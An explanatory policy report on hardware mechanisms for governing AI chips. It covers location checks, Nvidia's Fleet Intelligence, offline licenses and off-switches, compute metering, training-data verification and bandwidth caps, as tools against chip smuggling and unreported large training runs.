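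Brass and Aarne give these typical figures:

| Method | Precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | about 3 to 100 meters | Fake signals, and poor reception indoors |
| Nearby networks | about 50 to 500 meters in cities | Proxies and insecure protocols |
| Signal delay | about 10 to 1,000 km | Needs well-placed landmarks and a secret key |

The least precise method is the hardest to fake. For export rules written country by country, a few hundred kilometers is usually precise enough.

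### Cost and feasibility

Brass and Aarne concluded that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They think existing security features on Nvidia and AMD chips could probably support it through a firmware update, so chipmakers would not have to design new hardware. They estimate that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, though they call these figures extremely tentative. At the top of both ranges, 36 servers would cost about $810,000 over three years.

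Those are the only costs they itemize. Someone also has to write and secure the software, keep a record of which chips should respond, and pay people to follow up when one doesn't. A real program would surely cost more than $1 million. It could cost several times that and still be small compared with the roughly $55 million that BIS had for enforcement in 2024.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the location requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's reaction in private was "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which relays the interview, Foster added that the company never put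 this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The account rests on Foster's word alone, but Nvidia's own product, described below, makes it easy to believe.

Fist, Burga and Chilukuri's December 2024 CNAS paper proposes incentives for chipmakers to cooperate, including easier export terms for chips with suitable security features. A chip in Malaysia that is confirmed every day to be outside China is a smaller risk than one whose location is never checked after delivery, so BIS could reasonably demand less of its buyer. Brass and Aarne likewise hope that such checks would reduce the need for bans and license requirements covering whole countries.

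### Pings against inspections

Governments and chipmakers already have another way to find out where a chip is, which is to send somebody to look. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the options in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a CSET report that Feldgoise discussed in the interview with Tavenner. They reviewed five categories of method:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
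- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and pings

The CSET researchers judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also did on verifiability or accuracy. The researchers recommend that BIS let companies start with any method that meets the four criteria, rather than prescribing one.

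They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what the two qualifying methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would find. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

It isn't very surprising that the result holds in all 10 million simulated cases. An inspector has to travel to each data center, and BIS has very few officers in Asia to send, while another ping costs almost nothing once the landmarks are running. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert or how hard they would work to defeat a check, so it is sensible to simulate many combinations of assumptions. But the detection figures come from a model, not from trials against smugglers, and the result ranks the two methods without showing that either would catch a large share of the smuggling.

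According to Feldgoise, location checks produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but how much smuggling they would deter is "unknowable". No enforcement system could stop all smuggling, and the realistic aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings. Feldgoise also says that pings have "serious limitations that reduce [their] usefulness" and recommends supplementing them with physical inspections, especially for following up.

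That division of labor would have suited the Malaysian case. With regular pings, all 2,400 H100s would have stopped replying or become much slower to reply at about the same time, some weeks after Nvidia's inspection. One chip that stops replying may be broken or switched off, but thousands stopping in the same building would justify a second inspection. Somebody would still have to visit, because a missing reply doesn't show where the chip went.

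Regular checks also need a record of who bought which chip, because a verifier can't notice that a chip has failed to respond if it doesn't know the chip exists. Brass and Aarne think a central registry would also make faking locations at scale impractical for most non-state smugglers, since each chip would have to appear to be where its owner had registered it.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software to locate its chips and had been demonstrating it privately. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, The Standard's version of the report, describes the software as an optional update that would use the GPU's confidential computing features and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said it would locate a chip about as well as other internet-based services can.

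In its own announcement, Nvidia described an opt-in service that would help data center operators track power use, temperature and errors across all their GPUs. It added that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors. Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could locate a chip.

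Nvidia now offers the service, called Fleet Intelligence, free to all owners, operators and tenants of its data center GPUs. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent sends telemetry (readings about the machine's condition) to Nvidia's cloud service. It cannot change any settings, and Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can see what it collects. The GPUs also sign measurements of their firmware every day, or whenever the customer asks, and Nvidia's attestation service checks them.

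That attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor older Hopper chips, including H100s like those in the Malaysian case, but it cannot confirm their identity this way.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. It now describes the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that its staff will keep visiting customers' sites. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the change came days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress about China's access to Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens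 tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that Nvidia had already required cloud providers in that region to join a monitoring program to become official partners.

A hundred thousand GPUs is a modest number, given that Megaspeed alone had about 136,000 Nvidia chips. The new rule will raise the total, but it applies to cloud companies, so a smuggler's shell company can avoid it by claiming to be in another business.

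Of CNAS's proposals, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is closest to the December 2024 paper, which proposed country-level location checks that chipmakers could introduce quickly and did not call for a remote off switch. Fleet Intelligence has no off switch either, so Nvidia could discover through the service that some of its GPUs were in China and still be unable to disable them, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out. Under the January 2024 design, such a chip would eventually stop working because its operating license would expire.

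The more serious difference is how much the customer has to be trusted. In the CNAS design, the security module holds the key and the owner cannot interfere with it, while Nvidia's agent runs on a server that the owner controls. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence judges location from telemetry and communications delay, but Nvidia's technical description of the service includes no timed challenge. It describes a daily integrity check, which does not have to finish within a set time.

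The distance limit holds only if the GPU itself signs the reply that the landmark is timing. If the agent answers the timing test and the GPU signs only the daily measurements, a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer quickly and forward the attestation requests to the real GPUs in China. Both checks would pass. Reuters' mention of confidential computing suggests that Nvidia may have thought of this, but nothing it has published rules it out.

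Nvidia, which sells the chips, also runs the servers and judges the results. The customer gets a dashboard and can produce reports from it, and BIS sees the evidence when it audits. This is very different from BIS having its own landmarks, though it spares a small agency the work of building them. When Nvidia announced the requirement, it named no penalty for a provider whose GPUs stop reporting.

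The tool could still be useful against careless or moderately determined smugglers. Brass and Aarne compare imperfect location checks to a spam filter, which is worth having even though it misses the cleverest messages. The incentive CNAS had in mind also seems to work on at least one seller. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence could help get exports approved, "by all means, we're going to do it".

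### Where a chip is and who is using it

Joseph Hoefer objected in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) that location data would reveal little even if it were accurate. Hoefer gives the example of a GPU in a server in Singapore, which would have the same coordinates whether it was running cloud services for an American company or was part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

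Hoefer also says that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips disappear into servers inside complicated and opaque data centers. This is a weaker argument against pings, because a landmark can check which country a chip is in without identifying its rack. A check every few days would have been enough to expose the Malaysian shipment.

Location checks don't identify who is using a chip. A check on the servers that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba and other Chinese firms would have correctly placed them in a permitted country and raised no concern. As these checks improve, renting will look more attractive to Chinese companies that would otherwise have bought smuggled chips.

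Tim Fist's case for location checks does not depend on the checks revealing who is using a chip. He told Reuters in May 2025, for *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, that BIS has "no idea" which exported chips it should investigate first. A rough, country-level location would let the agency set aside the chips that are very likely where they should be and use its few officers to investigate the rest. It also helps that rented chips remain with a cloud company, which has customer records and can cut off a customer's access, while nobody can cut off access to a chip in a warehouse in Shenzhen.

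BIS has since targeted the rentals directly with its November 2026 rule, which Nvidia says it is implementing worldwide. To enforce that rule, officials need to know which data center a chip is in and who its tenants are. They can't learn either from a ping that puts a chip within 800 km of Singapore. Fleet Intelligence lets customers group their GPUs by site, but its agent collects only data about the machines. Nvidia could see how heavily a GPU in Malaysia was being used without learning who had rented it.

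## Licenses a chip needs in order to run

BIS might learn from location checks that a chip has gone to China, but stopping the chip from working there would require an operating license. This is a small signed file that lets one chip do a limited amount of work, after which the owner needs a new license. As O'Gara and colleagues note, the operating license is separate from the export license that a seller needs from BIS, although CNAS's January 2024 report suggests linking the terms of the two.

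### How a chip gets a license

Suppose that a chip in Malaysia has nearly used up its license. Renewal could take five steps:

1. The chip generates a new random number, called a nonce, and outputs it along with its own identity number.
2. The owner sends both to the licensing authority, over the internet or on a storage device that somebody carries.
3. The authority decides whether this owner may go on using this chip. If so, it writes a license containing the identity number, the nonce and an allowance, signs it with its private key and sends it back.
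4. The chip checks the signature against the authority's public key, and checks that the identity number and the nonce are its own.
5. The chip adds the allowance to an internal counter, which runs down as it works. At zero, the chip stops.

The chip rejects a forged license because the signature is invalid. It also rejects a license copied from another chip, which has the wrong identity number, and a license from an earlier month, which has an old nonce.

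Petrie's 2024 firmware design normally uses numbered licenses instead of a nonce. The chip accepts a license only if its number is higher than that of the last one it used. The chip can then store several licenses in advance, so its owner doesn't have to contact anyone each time one runs out. But the chip must permanently store the last number. If it burns one fuse bit per license, 30-day licenses use about 60 bits in five years, while daily licenses use about 1,800, far more than Petrie expects a chip to have spare. If a chip has no suitable memory, the design uses the nonce.

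### Limits on time and limits on operations

The December 2024 CNAS paper allows for licenses that expire after a set time and for licenses that expire after a set amount of work. Take a chip that performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the top speed of an H100 in training. A license for 2.6 × 10^21 operations would last

2.6 × 10^21 / 10^15 = 2.6 × 10^6 seconds,

or 30 days, if the chip ran at full load. At 40 percent load it would last 75 days. A license for 30 calendar days would end after 30 days in either case, even if the chip spent the whole month in a crate.

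An operations limit is closer to what a regulator of AI training cares about, but it requires a trustworthy count of operations, and the authority can't predict the day a given chip will stop. A time limit sets a definite date, but it requires a clock that keeps running when the chip has no power and that the owner can't set back.

Petrie chose to count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits. The sample license in the 2024 design allows 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 about a week at somewhat under 2 billion cycles per second. The clock ticks whether or not the chip is doing useful arithmetic, so the license roughly limits the time the chip spends switched on. Petrie thinks that is enough for a system meant only to enable or disable chips.

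### What happens at expiry

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published their own version of offline licensing ten days after the January 2024 CNAS report. O'Gara and colleagues divide it into licenses, meters and "throttling actions", which restrict the chip when it has no valid license. A throttling action could limit everything the chip does or just one capability, such as moving data to and from memory.

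In RAND's version, the chip falls back to 1 percent of its normal performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). At that speed, the 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian case would do the work of 24. They would be nearly useless for training a large model, but an owner whose license had lapsed by mistake could still start the machines, find the problem and request a renewal.

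*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for going further in this direction, with hardware that can slow AI work to varying degrees. It calls a complete shutdown too drastic, because not every threat requires one and because it would also stop other work on the same system. The paper says little about smuggling because its main concern is a dangerous AI model running on a legally owned chip.

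### Why the permission has to expire

An off switch that works by remote command is easy to defeat. A smuggler can disconnect the chip from the internet and put it in a shielded room, where no "off" signal will reach it. The sender also doesn't know where the chip is. For these reasons, Petrie's later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, uses what it calls a deadman's switch, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. The chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run, so a smuggler who isolates it will cause it to stop.

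However, licensing won't stop any smuggling if the authority renews every license on request. The Malaysian shell company could have applied every month on behalf of 2,400 chips in China and relayed the nonces and licenses. Petrie points out that smugglers would have to submit false applications to the regulator. That exposes them to discovery repeatedly instead of once, but people who had already deceived Nvidia's inspectors might well accept the risk.

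The authority therefore needs evidence to justify refusing a license. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri suggest combining licenses with location verification. If licenses lasted 30 days and each renewal required a passing location check, the 2,400 chips' licenses would have expired within a month of their last renewal in Malaysia. Inspections could also provide evidence. If inspectors found chips missing, the authority could stop renewing the licenses for just those chips, wherever they had gone.

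The December paper also describes an automatic version, in which the chip times its signals to a landmark server and throttles itself unless the timing shows that it is outside a restricted region. No one has to decide whether to throttle the chip, but it needs much stronger protection because the owner can now gain by tampering with its timing.

The authority can require new firmware at each renewal, so 30-day licenses would clear most security flaws from working chips within a month or two of a fix. But renewal can't force the update on an owner who exploits a flaw to skip the license check, because that owner never has to ask for another license.

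### Who signs

Aarne, Fist and Withers left open whether the manufacturer or a regulator should issue licenses. Petrie argues against chipmakers issuing them, because denying a license to a customer is bad publicity, which gives chipmakers a conflict of interest. Petrie would let chipmakers distribute approved licenses from their existing servers, which would spare the regulator most of the technical work.

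Fist, Burga and Chilukuri write that creating a license could require the agreement of several parties, including both governments and companies. This protects against theft, since a thief would need more than one private key. It also spreads the power to refuse a license, to an extent that depends on how many signatures are required. If there are three signers and all must sign, any one of them can stop every chip by not signing. If two signatures are enough, blocking a license also takes two signers. Petrie mentions a two-thirds rule as one possibility.

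A related idea is to require several parties to approve each large training run. Ansari rates it as speculative, and no prototype exists. One open question, which also applies to licenses, is what happens when a signer doesn't respond. A government backlog or holiday could disable chips if no response counts as refusal, but if it counts as consent, a party that wants to stop a chip has to object in time.

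Control also depends on where the chip keeps the authority's public key. In Petrie's 2024 design, the key is part of the firmware. The manufacturer signs the firmware, so it could replace the regulator's key with a different one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes wiring the key into the circuit, where nobody can change it after manufacture. But that also means nobody can replace it if the matching private key is stolen, so Petrie's suggestion of using different keys for different batches of chips seems essential.

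### Commercial precedents

CNAS's January 2024 report compares operating licenses to the product keys that unlock commercial software, and says companies already use hardware licenses of this kind. The December paper gives Intel On Demand and IBM's Capacity on Demand as examples.

Intel describes On Demand as a way to enable selected features on its Xeon server processors through a one-time license or metered billing. According to TechSpot, the features included accelerators for moving and analyzing data. Intel archived the project's public code on November 10, 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the company is discontinuing the program.

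Intel On Demand shows that a chipmaker can make a circuit's operation depend on a signed file. But Intel's licenses covered optional features, so a customer who never bought one still had a working processor. Under the CNAS scheme, an AI chip without a valid license would lose nearly all of its usefulness. Intel's customers also had far less reason to bypass the license check than a smuggler with $120 million worth of H100s would.

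Petrie also compares licensing to the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some gaming GPUs in 2021. Petrie thinks licensing would probably be simpler to build, because the chip wouldn't have to detect what kind of program it was running.

### Three ways to build it

Petrie's firmware design is the quickest. A chip that has passed its firmware check looks in its memory for an unused license. If it finds one, it records the license number, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work. Otherwise, it sends an error message requesting a license and performs no computation. The chip must also compare the meter with the allowance while running, because an owner could get around a check made only at startup by never switching the chip off. Petrie suggests tying these comparisons to operations that the chip performs often and that are hard to disable.

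The design is meant to stop cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips at once. Someone with the right equipment could still interfere with the meter's wiring or disable the part that halts the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rates firmware licensing as easy to implement but weak against tampering.

The design can cover chips already sold only if their owners install the update. Petrie suggests requiring installation by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. None of this would persuade someone in Shenzhen who already has smuggled H100s, no warranty and no plan to buy through legal channels. The update would reach lawful owners first, and would catch smuggled chips only if they already had the new firmware when they left the factory or their last lawful owner.

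The CNAS security module would take longer to put in place but resist more tampering. Aarne, Fist and Withers propose starting with firmware licenses, then moving to tamper-evident chips and eventually tamper-proof ones. Ansari reports that they allow about four years, in addition to development time, for the chips to become widespread enough.

Using a single module also means an attacker has only one target. In a glitching attack, for example, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip's voltage or fires a laser at the chip so that a circuit skips a security check. Such attacks are unreliable, but against one module the attacker may need to succeed only once.

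In the third design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each of the thousands of security blocks generates its own nonce, keeps its own allowance, and controls a simple but necessary function, such as part of the circuitry for addition or a switch that routes data. If a block's allowance reaches zero, its function stops and the chip no longer produces correct results. An attacker who bypassed 99 percent of 10,000 blocks would still have 100 left to bypass.

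Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks hold only the authority's public key, so in the main design the chip contains no secret to steal. Cutting and rewiring the circuits is also difficult because their features are too small for most common editing tools to resolve. Petrie aims to withstand a secret billion-dollar project to unlock 10,000 or more chips, and treats withstanding an openly hostile state as a more ambitious goal.

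Having many blocks doesn't help if they all share a flaw, so Petrie proposes mixing several designs on each chip, including some that would resist attack by a quantum computer and some that use no cryptography. Ansari's main criticism is that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single protective boundary around them.

Someone could also get around the blocks without disabling them. If the authority relies on location checks, a smuggler who extracts the chip's separate attestation key can fake the chip's location and receive genuine licenses. The license system would then be no more secure than the evidence used for each renewal.

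| Design | Time needed | What it resists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's firmware license | Within a year, for new and existing chips | Forged, copied and reused licenses | Physical attacks, and owners who don't install it |
| CNAS security module | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 more to spread | The same, plus physical tampering once hardened | A single target |
| Embedded off-switches | Years, and new chips only | Physical attacks that would have to defeat thousands of circuits | A stolen signing key or a flaw shared by all blocks |

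Ansari classifies hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Of the three designs, only the firmware one could plausibly have been in use by now, but no chipmaker has announced it.

### Refusing renewal and switching off

Fist, Burga and Chilukuri write in December 2024 that offline licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability", and that they do not advocate one. They say licensing could control access in a way that is consistent and predictable for the user. Nvidia and Chinese officials both object to kill switches, so it matters a good deal whether offline licensing is really different from one.

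Unlike someone with an at-will shutdown, who can stop a chip at any moment without warning, a licensing authority can only decline to sign the next license. The current license remains valid, and the owner knows how much of it is left.

With time-limited licenses, chips keep running for a while after the authority stops signing new ones. Suppose each license lasts 30 days and renewal dates are spread evenly over the month. If the authority stops signing today, half the chips will have stopped after 15 days and the last after 30. If every owner has two unused licenses in reserve for each chip, the last chip runs for 90 days. That gives owners enough time to finish some work, move data elsewhere or go to court.

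Shorter licenses reduce the delay before chips stop. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses daily licenses in several calculations and assumes two per block per day in one. An authority that signs licenses twice a day can stop every chip within twelve hours by withholding new ones. For a company partway through a three-month training run, this is hardly different from an immediate shutdown.

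Owners who keep a reserve of licenses have more protection, but Petrie's earlier paper calls this stockpiling and suggests that regulators prevent it by demanding proof that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing more. It says the number of licenses per chip should keep the burden on owners low while "retaining the ability to halt AI chip usage in an emergency".

A firmware update could remove the delay altogether. If the authority can require an update before it renews a license, the next version of the firmware could shorten the licenses or add a shutdown command. The manufacturer would have to sign that version, but a government with legal power over the manufacturer might be able to compel it to. An owner who accepted 90-day licenses when buying the chip would have no technical assurance that the term would still be 90 days a year later.

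Predictability is harder to secure than delay. The owner can see when a license will expire but can't tell from the chip whether the authority will renew it. How predictable renewal is depends on whether the authority has to follow published rules, give reasons and hear appeals. No chip design, including these three, could settle that.

Other researchers treat refusal to renew a license as a kind of shutdown. Ansari lists it under "remote performance degradation and disablement" and says the main objection is political, since many states will not accept that another government can disable their chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues welcome this power, calling offline licensing a "controllable pause button" that governments could use to halt AI development even after the chips are in use.

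The December sentence is therefore accurate about long licenses that an authority renews under fixed rules, but misleading about short ones that it renews at its discretion. CNAS has not specified a minimum term. A license meant to stop smuggling could last a month or more, because a smuggler whose chips stop working after a month still loses most of their value. A license meant to stop a dangerous training run has to be much shorter, which gives the authority most of the power that Fist and his colleagues say they don't want it to have.

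### Risks for lawful owners

A chip that needs a license to run can also stop when its owner has done nothing wrong. The simplest case is when the owner can't reach the licensing authority. Petrie proposes making licenses last for days, to allow time to restore the connection, and planning to deliver them by satellite link or on storage devices. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that military and industrial systems with no internet connection can check licenses locally and receive new ones by physical delivery.

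Longer licenses don't help after a power cut. In the embedded design, each block's allowance starts at zero when the chip is switched on. If a storm cut off a data center's power and network connection, all its chips would be locked when the power came back, no matter how much had been left on their licenses. Petrie's firmware design also loses the unused part of the current license at power-off, but the chip can start again with another license stored in its memory. An owner could use the same stored licenses to hold out against a regulator.

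The nonces are also a problem for sealed facilities, because each request from an embedded design sends out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data. The owner of a secret model cannot easily confirm that nothing else is hidden in it.

With a million chips, a thousand blocks on each and two licenses per block per day, the authority would have to produce 2 billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 per second. Only an automated system could do that, and its private keys would have to be in constant use, which makes them harder to protect. Anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licenses, and if someone destroyed every copy, all the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

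Defenses against tampering can also harm honest owners. Petrie's 2024 design compares several meters to detect interference, and a mismatch would trigger a destructive response, such as canceling the rest of the license. A meter that fails through ordinary wear could trigger the same response.

Faults matter most in the embedded design, because the owner needs essentially all of the blocks to work. Suppose each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year. A chip with 10,000 blocks would then have about a 1 percent chance of at least one failing, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about a thousand chips a year. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use, but expects chipmakers to manage the risk as they already do for the many other components on a chip.

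## Measuring computation and limiting large-scale training

CNAS's December 2024 paper describes two mechanisms that depend on what a chip's owner is doing with it. Metering measures how much work a chip does, and bandwidth bottlenecking limits how many chips can work closely together. Licenses and location checks don't depend on use, so a chip with a valid license works equally well for simulating the weather and for training a model that could help design a biological weapon.

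Both target large training runs, which several laws define by their number of arithmetic operations. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, and the EU AI Act imposes extra duties above 10^25. Governments mostly rely on developers to report the figure accurately. Ansari reviewed the rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found that none of the three had set up an independent technical way to check it.

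Suppose a developer plans a run of 10^26 operations on chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's top speed. The run takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs some 32,000 chips.

### Counting operations

Nvidia's chips already do much of the counting that metering requires. According to Ansari, the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use, and the data it exchanges with other chips and with the server's main processor. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri therefore expect metering to add little overhead beyond what owners already accept. But Nvidia built these counters for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari thinks a scheme based on them would be the weakest option against an owner who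 wants to cheat.

With a meter that the owner can't falsify, a developer could prove the size of a run like this:

1. The meter on each chip counts operations during the run.
2. The chip's trusted execution environment (TEE) reads the count, so the owner has no chance to change it on the way.
3. The security module signs the count with the chip's private key.
4. The developer sends the signed counts to the regulator, whose computer checks the signatures and adds up the counts.

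The regulator learns how much each chip computed but sees none of the code or data. In the example, each chip would report about 3.1 × 10^21 operations after 90 days, and the reports from 32,000 chips would add up to about 10^26 operations.

The sum covers the whole training run only if the developer lists every chip. A developer who left out a tenth of the chips used in a run of 10^26 operations would report 9 × 10^25 and fall below California's threshold. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want regulators to be able to verify which chips were connected to each other during a run, as well as how many operations each one recorded.

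Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would instead make the data center responsible for showing that it had complied. It would keep a register of everything its chips did, and a verifier would check it by repeating some of the declared jobs. The operator would then have to show that too little unexplained chip time remained for a forbidden run. A center with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days in a quarter, so it would have to account for more than two-thirds of them to rule out one run of 10^26 operations. The repeated jobs also have to run on computers that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

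Even a complete total of the computation done by a group of chips may differ from the amount that went into one model, because the same chips might also have run failed experiments and answered customers' questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a verifiable "receipt" for each intermediate result, such as a set of gradients (the corrections that a chip calculates for the model's internal numbers). The receipt records how much computation went into the result, and the next chip to use that result adds its own computation to the total.

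Chips in a large run constantly exchange results, so simply adding the totals on their receipts would count some work twice. Suppose chip A does 10 units of work and sends its result to chips B and C. B adds 5 units and C adds 7, so their receipts show 15 and 17. If chip D combines both results and adds the totals, its receipt will show 32 units, although A, B and C did only 22, because A's 10 units are counted twice. Each receipt therefore has to itemize where the work came from.

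A cruder option is to guess from the meter readings what kind of work a chip is doing. Ansari cites classifiers that used signals such as power use and network traffic to recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. The users in those tests weren't trying to hide anything. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a developer could disguise a training run by adding irrelevant computation or by splitting the work among several cloud companies.

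In April 2026, Ansari gave on-chip metering the same "requires R&D" rating as hardware off-switches, so it too has no working prototype. The most ambitious version uses the separate guarantee processor described earlier, which would inspect everything entering and leaving the AI chip. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* favors such modules but calls them "conceptual". In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

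### Checking which data went in

The 2023 executive order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A regulator who had only a count of operations could not tell which threshold applied. CNAS's January 2024 report suggests that verification could extend to the training data, perhaps with a "proof of training data" of the kind developed by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*.

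In their scheme, the developer gives a verifier the data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Choi and colleagues look for tests that use less computing power than repeating the entire run and comparing the results. A government that repeated every developer's runs would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

First, the developer must compute a hash of the whole dataset and use it to generate both the model's random starting values and the order in which the model sees the data. Changing a single bit of the data changes both, which makes it extremely hard to invent a second, innocent-looking dataset that would have produced the same model.

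The second test relies on a model's short-term memory. Just after training on a piece of text, a model predicts that text better than it predicts similar text it has never seen. For a piece of data *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the verifier calculates

M(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen data − loss on *d*,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the developer is telling the truth, M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model supposedly trained on *d*. If a stretch of training looks suspicious, the verifier can repeat just that stretch and check whether it ends near the developer's next checkpoint. The match won't be exact, because hardware adds small random differences.

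When they sample 1 percent of the data, the new tests use 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training, not counting any repeated stretches. For the run of 10^26 operations, the tests would need about 420 chips for 90 days. A large developer could easily spare these chips, but a regulator would have to obtain them.

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (internal numbers), trained on 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments). Under the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, this training took about 6.5 × 10^18 operations, so the example run is about 15 million times larger. The researchers also found the memory effect in public models with up to a billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but it seemed to weaken near the end of training.

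The tests caught transcripts that joined two separate runs, transcripts with invented checkpoints, and developers who skipped data they claimed to have used. Undeclared extra data was harder to catch. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added computer code amounting to 5 percent of the data in a single stretch of training. The memory test found nothing, because a verifier can't test for data it doesn't know about. But the model had changed unusually much in that stretch, and repeating the stretch exposed the difference. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few stretches would escape detection, which is a serious gap if the regulator is worried about a small collection of dangerous biology papers.

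The protocol also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because there is no dataset to hash in advance. AI companies now rely heavily on this kind of training. Another problem is that the verifier sees the developer's data, code and model, which a TEE is supposed to make unnecessary. Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

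Later proposals address parts of this. The receipts in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* could contain hashes of the data, so that a developer could later prove to an auditor which data the chips had used. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses cryptography to tie a model's answers to an approved dataset without revealing the data or the model, although it gives statistical assurance rather than proof of every training step. *PoTS* (2025) targets hidden triggers planted in the training data by having an auditor check individual steps against the declared recipe during training. Each check is three times faster than the training step, so checking every step would still take about a third as long as the run.

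### Limiting how many chips can connect

In October 2023 BIS asked for ideas for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models, and said it might exempt chips with such hardware from some controls. Bandwidth bottlenecking is one answer. With a cap of 256 chips, the run that took 32,000 chips 90 days would take

2.9 million chip-days / 256 = about 11,300 days, or 31 years.

Fist, Burga and Chilukuri sketch two ways to build a cap. In one, each chip holds a list of approved peers. Two chips exchange identity numbers before they communicate, and if either is missing from the other's list, the connection slows down or fails. In the other, chips count the devices on their fast network. If the count is too high, they slow down, stop, or switch off features useful for training. The exporter could update the limits after the sale to keep up with changes in how developers train models.

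Counting devices is simpler, because an update only has to change one number, but a chip can count only the devices it can detect. The December paper gives NVLink as an example of a network on which a chip could count devices. In a typical H100 server, NVLink joins eight GPUs, and larger clusters connect their servers through separate network equipment. A GPU that counted only the devices on its NVLink network would therefore count eight whether it was in a university laboratory or a cluster of 100,000.

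Kulp and colleagues' RAND paper, which proposed offline licensing, is also the source of the "fixed set". As O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, describe it, the chips come assembled into a pod. Each chip has permission to connect only to the others in its pod, and the pod as a whole has very little bandwidth to the outside. The chips test for changes such as altered firmware or an added chip, and stop working if they find any. (CNAS's December paper uses "fixed set" for bandwidth bottlenecking in general, and one of its endnotes mistakenly applies the name to offline licensing.)

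O'Gara and colleagues contrast this fixed set with an adjustable cap, where chips identify each other cryptographically and an authority can raise or lower the permitted number. A fixed set gives an attacker no remote command to forge, but it is awkward to repair because some failures require a new chip, which the pod is designed to reject. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a pod of 256 would have a failure about every eight days.

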